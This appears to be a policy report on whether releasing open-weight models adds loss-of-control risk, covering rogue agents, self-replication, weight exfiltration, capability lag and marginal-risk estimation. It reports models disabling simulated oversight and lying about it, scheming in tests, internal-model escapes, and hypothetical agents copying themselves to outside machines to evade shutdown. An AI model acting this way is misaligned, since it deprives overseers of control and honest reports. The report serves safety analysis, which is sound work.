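# Do open-weight AI models add loss-of-control risk beyond misuse risk?

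## What open weights, misuse and loss of control mean

An open-weight AI model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and others use the model through the developer's service. Governments and researchers mostly discuss open weights as a misuse problem, in which someone with bad intentions downloads a capable model, removes its refusals and uses it to do harm. Open weights might also make loss of control more likely, meaning that an AI agent ends up running with nobody in charge of it, whether or not anyone wanted that. An opposing view is that this danger comes mainly from the stronger closed systems inside AI companies.

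### Weights and degrees of access

Nearly all current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A model's weights are numbers, most of which set how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs on a vast stock of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a set of files that contain the weights. To write text, a computer turns the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the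 process. Anyone who has the files can generate text this way without having paid for the training.

A developer can choose among several levels of access between keeping a model entirely in-house and letting anyone download it. It may offer the model only inside an app, let other people's software send it requests through a programming interface (an API), or let customers fine-tune it through that interface. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model, which can change its abilities or remove its trained refusals. All three options count as closed because the weights never leave the developer's machines.

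An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one, although people often use the terms interchangeably. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. Many also attach licence terms, which are hard to enforce once the weights are published. The weights are what matter for loss of control, because an AI agent trying to keep itself running would need them but not the training data.

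In this report, "the frontier" means the most capable models that exist at a given time, including those that companies have built but not released. The best open-weight models are months rather than years behind it.

### What it takes to run a model

Model weights do nothing on their own, and running them requires software to serve the model and processors with enough memory. The model also needs a harness if it is to take actions as well as answer prompts.

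Memory is usually the tightest constraint. The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model, and the space they need is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the storage for each. A model with 120 billion weights, at half a byte each, needs about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill thirteen such chips and leave little room for working memory. Open-weight models span this whole range and more. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

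In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the misuse risk from the largest open models to lie mostly with well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. An agent that nobody controls would face the same constraint and would have to rent suitable machines, break into them, or find someone willing to provide them.

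Serving software loads the weights into memory, accepts requests and sends back the model's output. Good serving software is free to download. The harness, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The model proposes an action in text, such as opening a web page or running a command. The harness carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes the next one. A model that uses a harness to pursue a goal with little or no supervision is an AI agent.

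An agent's abilities come largely from the weights, while its notes, passwords and record of the task normally sit in the harness's files, so a working copy of the agent needs both, on a machine that can run them. A closed service supplies the weights, processors and serving software, and the customer often brings only a harness. Someone who downloads an open model has to arrange the hardware and software as well, but does not then depend on the developer for anything.

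### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

Anyone who downloads a model can alter it. Developers of closed models filter their inputs and outputs, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs a model on their own machine can switch such filters off. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are also easy to remove. Researchers have tried to make them resistant to tampering, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples can undo the current methods within minutes. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better. In the Institute's joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences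 that developers add afterwards. But this filtering removes knowledge of a subject, such as how to make a pathogen. It is less clear what developers would filter out to stop an agent from evading shutdown, since the skills it would need are largely those of ordinary system administration.

Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken its safety training. Some closed services also let customers fine-tune models, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way, but the altered weights stay on machines where the developer can inspect and delete them.

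A person who downloads the model can also run it without the developer watching. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, scan their requests for signs of abuse and cut them off. In a table, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's ability to curb misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for open-weight ones. Even a developer that can watch its model may still miss what the model is doing. And a person who runs an open model on rented machines still has an account with a cloud company, which can close it.

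Finally, anyone who downloads a model can keep it permanently. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can slow a model's spread by taking it down, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have. The developer of a closed model can also patch a newly discovered weakness for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open model can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also draws this contrast.

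People also value open models for these freedoms. Researchers can study the models' internal workings, hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and nobody can take a model away from a user who relies on it.

### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person intentionally uses a model to cause harm, and the model does what that person wants. Bengio and colleagues define "malicious use" similarly, as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. For example, Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

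Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and nobody can readily stop or correct it. Suppose a company sets an agent to manage its servers. The agent starts a second copy of itself on an outside machine because that helps it finish the task, and the copy keeps working after the company shuts down the original. Although nobody meant any harm, the copy is now a rogue agent, which is an agent that keeps acting with no person directing it or able to shut it down at will.

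Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, reserving the term for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts they survey take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously, while others find them implausible. A single rogue agent that a cloud company finds and deletes after a fortnight would fall well short of their definition. It still makes sense to count such a case as loss of control when judging open weights, because small failures are easier to study and could plausibly lead to larger ones. But evidence that small failures are possible is not evidence that severe ones are likely.

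Bengio and colleagues write that a severe loss of control requires three conditions at once. The system must have the abilities to undermine human control, such as planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to stop it. It must tend to use them that way, either because someone directed it to or because its training left it with aims that conflict with what people intended. And its environment must give it the opportunity, for example through internet access or permission to spend money. In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities. They also described laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

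Open release affects each condition differently. It does not in itself make a model more capable, though later fine-tuning may. It lets outsiders change the model's propensities, deliberately or by accident. Its clearest effect is on the environment, because the developer no longer controls where the model runs or what it is allowed to access.

Official documents tend to treat misuse and loss of control separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers misuse, including deliberate retraining, in its entry on open-weight models, while its entry on loss of control is about developers that automate their own safety work and oversight. The two are harder to separate in practice. A person may deliberately set an agent loose, which is misuse, and then be unable to stop it, which is loss of control. Some flaws are also passed on with the weights. Bengio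 and colleagues mention that people who build on an open model inherit any ability it has to get around monitoring.

### Where a rogue agent would get its model

When an agent is built on a closed model, its harness sends a request at every step to the developer's service, which runs the model, and waits for the reply. Each request carries a key tied to an account that somebody pays for, and the developer can usually examine the traffic. If the developer closes the account, the agent stops, wherever its harness is running.

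Such an agent could try to keep its access to the service by using stolen keys or new accounts. The developer could still shut the agent off as long as it could tell the agent's requests from those of ordinary customers. To run without the service, the agent would need the weights themselves. Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of a closed model's weights out of its developer's systems, whether by people or by the model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, although they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. An agent working inside the developer's own company is better placed to copy the weights than a customer's agent, because it may already have access to the machines that store them.

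An agent that runs on an open model can get the model's weights without stealing them, either by copying the files from its own machine, if it has access to them, or by downloading them from a public site. It doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer can't stop it by closing one. But the agent still needs hardware, so the owner of the machine, the cloud company or whoever handles the payments could intervene. Although nobody can recall an open model's weights, someone may still be able to stop a particular agent that runs on them.

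An agent running on a closed model could also download an open model, pass on its notes and task, and leave that successor running after its own access to the closed model ended. The successor would probably be weaker, but it could run without the closed developer's service.

### The two answers

One answer is that open release adds little to the risk of losing control. The most capable systems are the most able to escape oversight, and they run inside AI companies, close to valuable hardware and their own weights. A framework by Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the open-model developer Z.AI, leaves loss of control out of its list of risks. They omit it because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears.

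The other answer is that open release makes rogue agents more likely even if no one sets out to create them, because the developer can no longer shut the model down and the weights are available without theft. On this view, a somewhat weaker model that anyone can modify anywhere, without central monitoring, may be a more likely source of rogue agents than a stronger model whose developer keeps it secured.

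Choosing between them means settling several narrower matters, in roughly this order:

1. Which cases count as loss of control and which as misuse, and what baseline to use for marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it.
2. How long the capability lag is, meaning the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it, and what anyone can do with the delay.
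3. Whether open models are capable of self-replication, which means setting up a working copy of themselves on another machine.
4. Whether those copies could hold on to hardware, keep running and spread while people tried to remove them.
5. Whether an open model would do any of this when nobody had asked it to.
6. How closed frontier systems compare on the same points.
7. What defenders lose when weights are open, and what they gain.
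8. How to combine these estimates into a decision about a particular release.

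## How to separate loss of control from misuse and choose a baseline

People who argue about open weights and loss of control often have different events in mind. Some picture a criminal with a self-spreading agent, some a hobbyist who leaves an agent running unattended, and some a model that escapes on its own initiative. These events differ in whether anyone wants the harm and whether anyone can still stop the agent, and open weights affect each one differently.

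### Four cases

A directed attack, in which a person uses an agent as a tool from start to finish, is purely misuse. A criminal might have an agent break into a company's network, then read the agent's findings each evening and choose the next target. If the criminal closes the program, the attack ends.

In a fire-and-forget attack, the attacker launches an agent with instructions to break into machines, copy itself onto them and carry on, and keeps no way to stop it. Computer worms have worked this way for decades without AI. The worm that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended. An AI agent that could change its methods as defenders blocked them would be harder to clear up than a fixed program. This is misuse, because the attacker means harm, but once the agent has spread nobody controls it, and arresting the attacker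 would not stop it.

In surrendered control, an operator gives an agent a goal and the means to pursue it, then stops supervising it, either carelessly or deliberately. The best-known attempt is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous developer took AutoGPT, an early harness, and gave it the goals "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". It did no serious damage. AutoGPT relied on OpenAI's closed models, so OpenAI could have ended the experiment by closing an account, and the developer could have done so by closing the program. If the agent had run on an open model, only the developer and the owner of the hardware could have intervened.

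Operators may have motives other than malice or mischief. Bengio and colleagues mention people who want less human control over AI, and people who grow attached to AI systems and want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. They consider it very uncertain how common such people are and whether such people could direct future systems in this way.

In an unprompted departure, the agent does something its operator did not want and nobody asked for, like the server-managing agent that started a copy of itself on an outside machine. This can happen even when nobody has been reckless. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under its training conditions.

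| Case | Does a person intend harm? | Can anyone readily stop it? | Misuse? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed attack | Yes | Yes, the attacker | Yes | No |
| Fire-and-forget attack | Yes | Not once it has spread | Yes | Yes, once it has spread |
| Surrendered control | Sometimes | Depends on the operator and the host | Sometimes | Yes, if nobody can |
| Unprompted departure | No | Depends on where it runs | No | Yes, if nobody can |

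Whether open weights add loss-of-control risk depends largely on whether fire-and-forget attacks and surrendered control count as loss of control. If they don't, the risk comes from models departing from instructions unprompted, and publishing the weights does not in itself change how likely that is. A stronger closed model with the same tendencies would be better able to act on them. Open weights would still matter, because outsiders can retrain the model and run it unmonitored, but the main worry would be the systems inside AI companies.

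If they do count, the model needs no tendency of its own, because a person supplies the motive. The number of people able to try then matters, since a single determined or careless person may be enough. A closed developer can refuse such a customer or cut one off, but the publisher of an open model cannot.

An analyst could reasonably classify both cases as misuse, because laws and customer checks work on people, and counting the same event under two headings would overstate the harm from a release. But finding and removing a spreading agent takes much the same work whoever started it. A misuse assessment normally measures how much a model helps an attacker, and may not cover whether the attacker could stop the agent.

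The simplest solution is to record the cause and the resulting state separately. The cause may be a person's intent, a person's neglect or the model's own tendencies. The state counts as loss of control if nobody can readily stop the agent, whatever the cause. This method counts each event once and lets readers who care only about unprompted departures pick them out.

### How official and expert assessments classify open weights

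Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks off their list for lack of evidence that open release worsens either. They focus on dual-use abilities and unmonitored misuse. To support this focus, they cite the United Nations panel's preliminary report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Singapore Consensus.

All three discuss open weights chiefly as a misuse problem. In their chapter on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues stress that malicious users can easily remove safeguards and that nobody can recall the weights. The Singapore Consensus likewise covers open weights under misuse. In its executive summary, the United Nations panel lists malicious use by novices separately from the lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and it doesn't link the lack of control methods to open weights.

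But this emphasis does not show that open release leaves the risk of loss of control unchanged. Some of the same experts also define loss of control broadly enough to include the disputed cases. Bengio and colleagues include systems that someone designs or instructs to undermine human control, though they say the more common concern is misalignment, in which the tendency to conflict with human control comes from the system itself. The Singapore Consensus says that loss of control could result from deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems, and it cites projects in which agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Under either description, a careless or ideological operator could cause loss of control with an open model.

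Tse and colleagues have sensible reasons for restraint. A list of every conceivable risk would be no use to a developer, and they are willing to revise theirs. But evidence could be slow to appear because, as they note, decentralised release makes it harder to track how models spread and what people do with them. When few people can notice an event, a lack of reports is weak evidence of how often it happens.

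Parts of their own analysis are also hard to reconcile with the exclusion. They define a threat source as anything that could trigger a harmful outcome, and their examples include misalignment inside the model and unexpected behaviour that emerges from its surroundings. They write that open-weight models add threat sources in every category, partly because community fine-tuning makes behaviour less predictable. They also class the accidental erosion of safety training as an accident risk, but that accident would result in loss of control if the model became an agent that nobody could stop.

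Elsewhere, the framework still lists loss of control among the "red lines" at which a developer should suspend a release. This is not a contradiction, because a model able to escape control could be too dangerous to publish whether or not publication made escape more likely. Tse and colleagues are therefore not advising developers to ignore loss of control.

### The view that this is a laboratory problem

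Many safety researchers have reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In August 2024, a visitor to the Constellation Research Center, where many of them work, asked several about open models. Most were much less worried about losing control of open models than of systems inside AI companies. These were informal conversations with a small group, so they show that some specialists held this view but not how common it was.

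The reasoning relies on the capability lag. Companies' internal models are ahead of open ones, so dangerous abilities and tendencies should appear there first. The company would notice and tell the world, and other developers or governments would then keep models with the same abilities from becoming public. If all this works, the lag gives society a warning period, and open models never reach the point where losing control of one would be a disaster.

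Critics dispute each step. First, they doubt that a company would disclose an incident. In early 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, arguably the strongest disclosure promise by any laboratory, covered summaries of safety tests on deployed models but not on models still in development. Competition and profit also give companies reasons to keep quiet. Some incidents have since become public, including the escapes of internal models from OpenAI and Anthropic that the Center for AI Safety has described, but outsiders cannot tell what share of all incidents these represent.

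People would also have to recognise a warning when they saw one, and there was no agreed standard for what counted as a serious control risk. In December 2024, researchers published tests in which leading models schemed, meaning they secretly pursued a goal that conflicted with what the people in charge wanted. Specialists disagreed about whether the results were worrying, and senior policymakers barely reacted.

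Even a clear warning might not stop other developers from publishing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that the benefits of open models would continue to outweigh the risks, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were also committed to open release. If even one developer publishes an equally capable model, restraint by the others achieves little, because everyone can download that model. Governments had made no commitment to intervene. A California bill, SB 1047, contained fairly modest provisions on open models, and industry fiercely opposed it. An effective rule would also have to apply far beyond one state.

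These objections are strong against the idea that the lag protects people automatically, since it protects them only if somebody uses the time. They do not show that an open model is likely to go rogue. To argue that, a critic needs a further premise, usually that once enough people have access to a capable agent, someone will eventually try anything that is possible, as the developer of ChaosGPT did. That is believable for fire-and-forget attacks and surrendered control. It offers little support for the claim that open models will depart from instructions unprompted, which depends on the models and on how people fine-tune them.

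If a company hides its incidents, that is a reason to worry about its own systems as well as the open models that will follow, so the objections don't show that the laboratories are safe either.

### Marginal risk

Both sides need to say what they are comparing open release with. Most later writers use the framework from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines marginal risk relative to closed models, older technologies or some other reference point. For example, if an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens that anyone can also find on the internet, its answer alone doesn't show that releasing the model made an attack more likely.

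Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues graded seven misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the method themselves, using the evidence of early 2024, and found a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws and a considerable one for sexual images made without the subject's consent.

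They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because each covered a different part of the problem. People arguing over loss of control also disagree partly for this reason. But their definition covers only "intentional misuse", and in a footnote they exclude what they call "speculative AI takeover scenarios".

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the idea in a 2024 report on open weights, required by a presidential executive order. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out ever restricting them. This conclusion also rests mainly on misuse. In the *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA considers two dangers, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. It mentions human control over highly capable systems in passing, as something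 malicious users might make harder.

Neither document examined whether open weights add to the risk of losing control, so neither is evidence that they add little. Their method can still be useful if the analyst adapts it. The threat may have no human attacker behind it, so the analyst first has to specify which of the four cases is under study and how the agent would get its hardware. The existing risk includes ordinary computer worms and agents that run on closed models. The existing defences include antivirus software, cloud companies' power to close accounts, and monitoring by developers of closed models.

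Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge their framework can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. That limitation matters more for loss of control than for fraud or phishing, where police and companies have long records of real cases. They also say the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't by itself settle whether to release a model.

NTIA's *Background* chapter contains a stricter test. For a risk to count as marginal there, it has to meet three conditions together:

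- It is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same kind.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from models that developers will publish in future, over and above the open models that people already have.

NTIA chose the test partly to avoid treating open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It adds that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because other systems are equally unsafe. It also says that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

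### Three baselines

The same release can look dangerous or harmless depending on what the analyst compares it with. For loss of control, the most useful baselines are a world where people can use the model only through a closed service, the world with its existing open models, and a world where someone steals the closed weights.

Open release adds the most risk when the baseline is a closed service. Nobody has to steal the weights, outsiders can retrain the model in private, and the developer can't shut down every copy. This baseline suits a developer deciding whether to publish a model more capable than any existing open one. But the comparison has to use the closed service as it really operates. Kapoor and colleagues note that looking for software flaws with a closed model isn't necessarily misuse, so the developer has to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones that may look the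 same. A rogue agent whose requests resembled routine system administration would be at least as hard to detect.

Tse and colleagues use this comparison when they write that open release does not appear to worsen loss of control relative to proprietary release. That may be an accurate description of the evidence, but it is harder to accept as a claim about how rogue agents could arise, because openly released models lack the off switch that proprietary models have.

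A new release usually adds much less risk when the baseline is existing open models. Someone who wants to set an agent loose can already download a model, and so can an agent trying to set up a successor. The new model adds risk only through its improvements, such as greater skill or lower hardware requirements. Existing open models are the realistic baseline for most releases, since nobody can withdraw the earlier weights.

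It has two weaknesses. The first is that small additions accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by a tenth, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the risk ends up about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The second is that the baseline changes, because people keep improving open models after release. In early 2025, for instance, researchers found that about a thousand worked examples were enough to teach an existing open model to reason at length before it answered. A model that looked harmless at release may therefore become more capable later, and a comparison based on its original test scores will then understate what people already have.

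The third comparison is with closed weights that may leak anyway. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it leaked onto the public internet within days, in March 2023. If every frontier model were certain to leak like this, an open release would only make the weights public sooner.

However, theft is not certain, and a thief may not share the model. A government or criminal group that stole a frontier model would have a reason to guard the files, because it benefits from being one of the few to hold them. Only a few well-resourced groups would then have the model, whereas open release makes it available to everyone. This difference matters little for a fire-and-forget attack by the thief, but it matters a great deal for surrendered control by hobbyists, who would never see the stolen files. An analyst should therefore weight this baseline by the probability of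 theft, and should separate thefts that stay secret from leaks that reach the public. A stolen model might also be more capable than any open one, so theft is a danger in itself as well as a point of comparison.

A claim that a release "adds little marginal risk" is incomplete without a baseline. If the model only matches the best existing open one, the claim could be true when the baseline is existing open models but false when it is closed services.

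### Splitting the risk into factors

Evidence about rogue agents comes in pieces. One experiment may test whether a model can copy itself, and another whether it resists shutdown. A simple formula shows how the pieces fit together. Over a fixed period, such as a year:

expected damage = N × R × H × P × D

- N is the number of deployments, meaning separate agents that people set running with enough access to tools and the internet to cause trouble. The number of downloads is a poor substitute, since many downloaded models never run as agents and one download can supply thousands of agents.
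- R is the chance that a deployment turns into a rogue agent.
- H is the chance that an agent which has gone rogue secures somewhere to run, meaning suitable hardware whose owner doesn't know about it or won't turn it off.
- P is the chance that an agent with somewhere to run persists. It has to keep going for some chosen length of time, say a month, despite technical faults, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.
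- D is the average damage that an agent does if it gets that far.

The marginal risk of a release is the expected damage with the release minus the expected damage under the chosen baseline. Both estimates should include damage from closed models, because some people will run the new open model instead of a closed one, which doesn't add to the total number of deployments.

The disputed cases differ in which terms of the formula are high from the start. Someone who launches a fire-and-forget attack intends the agent to run beyond recall, so R is high. An operator who surrenders control may also hand over a server and money to pay for it, which would make H high. In an unprompted departure, the agent has to get through every stage without such help. A single average across these cases would mean very little, so it is better to calculate the product for each case and add the results.

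Open release could raise N by letting more people run capable agents. It could also raise R, because outsiders may weaken the model's training and run it without monitoring. It makes H easier to achieve, since an agent that needs a copy of its weights can download one, and it raises P because the developer can no longer cut the agent off. D is likely to be lower than for a frontier closed model as long as open models lag behind. The risk also depends on the setting. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new machines, unlike a customer-service chatbot.

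Even so, the formula is only a way to organize the estimate, and its main weakness is that the factors are not independent. A more skilled agent is better at finding a host and at staying on it, and can do more damage once there. Suppose that half of all rogue agents always fail at both finding a host and surviving, while the other half always succeed at both. Measuring the two skills separately across all the agents would give one half for each, and multiplying them would suggest that a quarter of rogue agents persist, when in fact half do. Measuring P only among agents that found a host for themselves avoids this error, but researchers usually place a model at the start of one stage and test that stage alone.

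Deployments are not independent either. Thousands of agents may run on the same weights, and Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can cause correlated failures across everything built on it. An average does not distinguish one rogue agent a week from fifty on the same day, although the fifty would be much harder to deal with. Cloud companies would also probably tighten their checks after the first serious incident, which would make earlier estimates of H and P too high.

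D is hard to estimate because most rogue agents might do almost nothing while a very few do enormous harm. The average would then depend almost entirely on events that nobody has observed. The formula also leaves out any damage an agent does before it finds a new host, such as deleting its operator's files.

Finally, the formula treats each deployment as a single agent, but a rogue agent can copy itself. If each copy produces, on average, less than one surviving copy, the outbreak dies out and the formula needs only a modest correction. If the average is above one, the number of agents grows until they run out of suitable machines or defenders catch up. The total damage then depends far more on how long the growth lasts than on how many deployments started it.

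## How far open models lag and what the delay is worth

The damage a rogue agent could do depends partly on how capable its model is, and the best open models are behind the best closed ones. In measurements from late 2026, the gap was about three months on general tests and six to seven months on hacking. Some people conclude that open models can therefore add little to the risk of losing control. Whether they are right depends on what happens during those months, and on whether a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability or only when it is strong relative to the systems defending against it.

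### How researchers measure the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the general lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. For each major open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes a stronger open model. None had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Other well-known open models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at release.

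The hacking figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results into an index with one score per model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open model on the cybersecurity version of this index in October 2026, scoring 160. That put it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

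*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates from AISI's own hacking tests that leading open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag depended on the length of the task. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan, and a rogue agent would need both abilities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing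 centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

The general and hacking figures differ partly because open models lag more in some subjects than others. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The date of measurement also matters, because Epoch AI measured the hacking gap in mid-October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Raschka puts its predecessor, Kimi K3, 95 days behind at release, which Moonshot had planned for the end of July. If no open model scored higher on Raschka's index between then and mid-October, the general gap had also reached nearly six months.

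Both figures may understate the lag in practical work. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. Some of the difference could also come from faulty hosting, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to serve the open models. Epoch AI's staff gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

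The gap shows no steady trend. Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap AISI measured in hacking narrowed over roughly the same period.

### Unreleased models make the true gap longer

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The full capability lag is the public lag plus the time the company had the model before releasing it. That extra time can be as long as the public lag. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, in April 2025, though it may have changed the model in between. An open model three months behind the public version of such a model would have been about seven months behind the company.

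The extra months help only people who know about the unreleased model. If the company keeps quiet until release, everyone else has only the public lag to prepare. The more capable system is already running inside the company by then, so a longer hidden lead also means a longer period in which the main danger is inside the company.

All these measurements give the age of the closed models that today's open models have matched, but someone planning defences needs to know when open models will match today's best closed models. Past lags are the best available guide, but the next one could be longer or shorter.

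### The argument that the lag keeps open models a minor risk

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, puts open models' lag behind closed ones at about six months and predicts that it will stay there. The essay argues that if the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend, they will have six months to warn people about dangerous open models and help prepare for them. Even after that, defenders will have the stronger models.

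The essay also says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so its main condition, that the closed models are aligned, may not hold. Its conclusion about open models would still partly hold. If the closed models are aligned, they can help contain weaker open ones, and if they aren't, they are the greater danger because they are more capable. In both cases, an open model is unlikely to be the first system able to take over from humans. Open models could still cause smaller losses of control, because an agent doesn't have to be the most capable in the world to keep running on someone's server.

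The argument also assumes that dangerous behaviour will show up first in closed systems. This is reasonable for abilities, since closed models reach most of them first, but less certain for propensities, because people can retrain an open model in ways no company would try on its own systems.

Even a closed model may show no warning signs. The same essay argues that a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. If so, people could not rely on a small incident to alert them. They would have to test the model deliberately, and the tests would reveal the danger only if the model failed to deceive the testers.

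### What has to happen in time

The lag protects people only if four steps are complete before open models catch up. Someone has to notice the danger, disclose it, and get agreement on a response. Defenders then have to fix the weaknesses those models could exploit and get the fixes onto the machines at risk.

An agreement among all capable developers to hold back their models would make repair less urgent, and good enough repairs would reduce the harm from a release. But the agreement has to cover the leading developers. By Raschka's measure, the best US open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026, so a rule that stopped only American releases would not have lengthened open models' lag.

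The timeline below uses a public lag of three to seven months, in line with the measurements above. The other durations are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A company's internal model becomes able to keep itself running without permission |
| 1 | The company's testers notice |
| 3 | The company releases the model and discloses what they found |
| 6 | Governments and developers agree on a response; an open model catches up if the public lag is three months |
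| 10 | Repairs reach most machines; an open model catches up if the public lag is seven months |

With a seven-month lag, the repairs are finished just in time. With a three-month lag, the agreement comes just as the open model is released, and the repairs are four months late. If the company had disclosed the problem when it noticed it in month 1, the agreement would have come in month 4 and the repairs in month 8. That would leave two months to stop the release even with the three-month lag, so prompt disclosure can matter as much as the lag.

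### A partial test in 2026

The spread of hacking ability in 2026 shows how some of these steps went. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted access to it, and warned that others would soon have similar abilities. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. The notice and disclosure steps therefore went well. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that about eleven weeks later the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare.

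Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview, and published its weights. No agreement prevented the release. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 reached the level that caused the alarm in April, although Epoch AI's index puts it slightly lower, at 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview.

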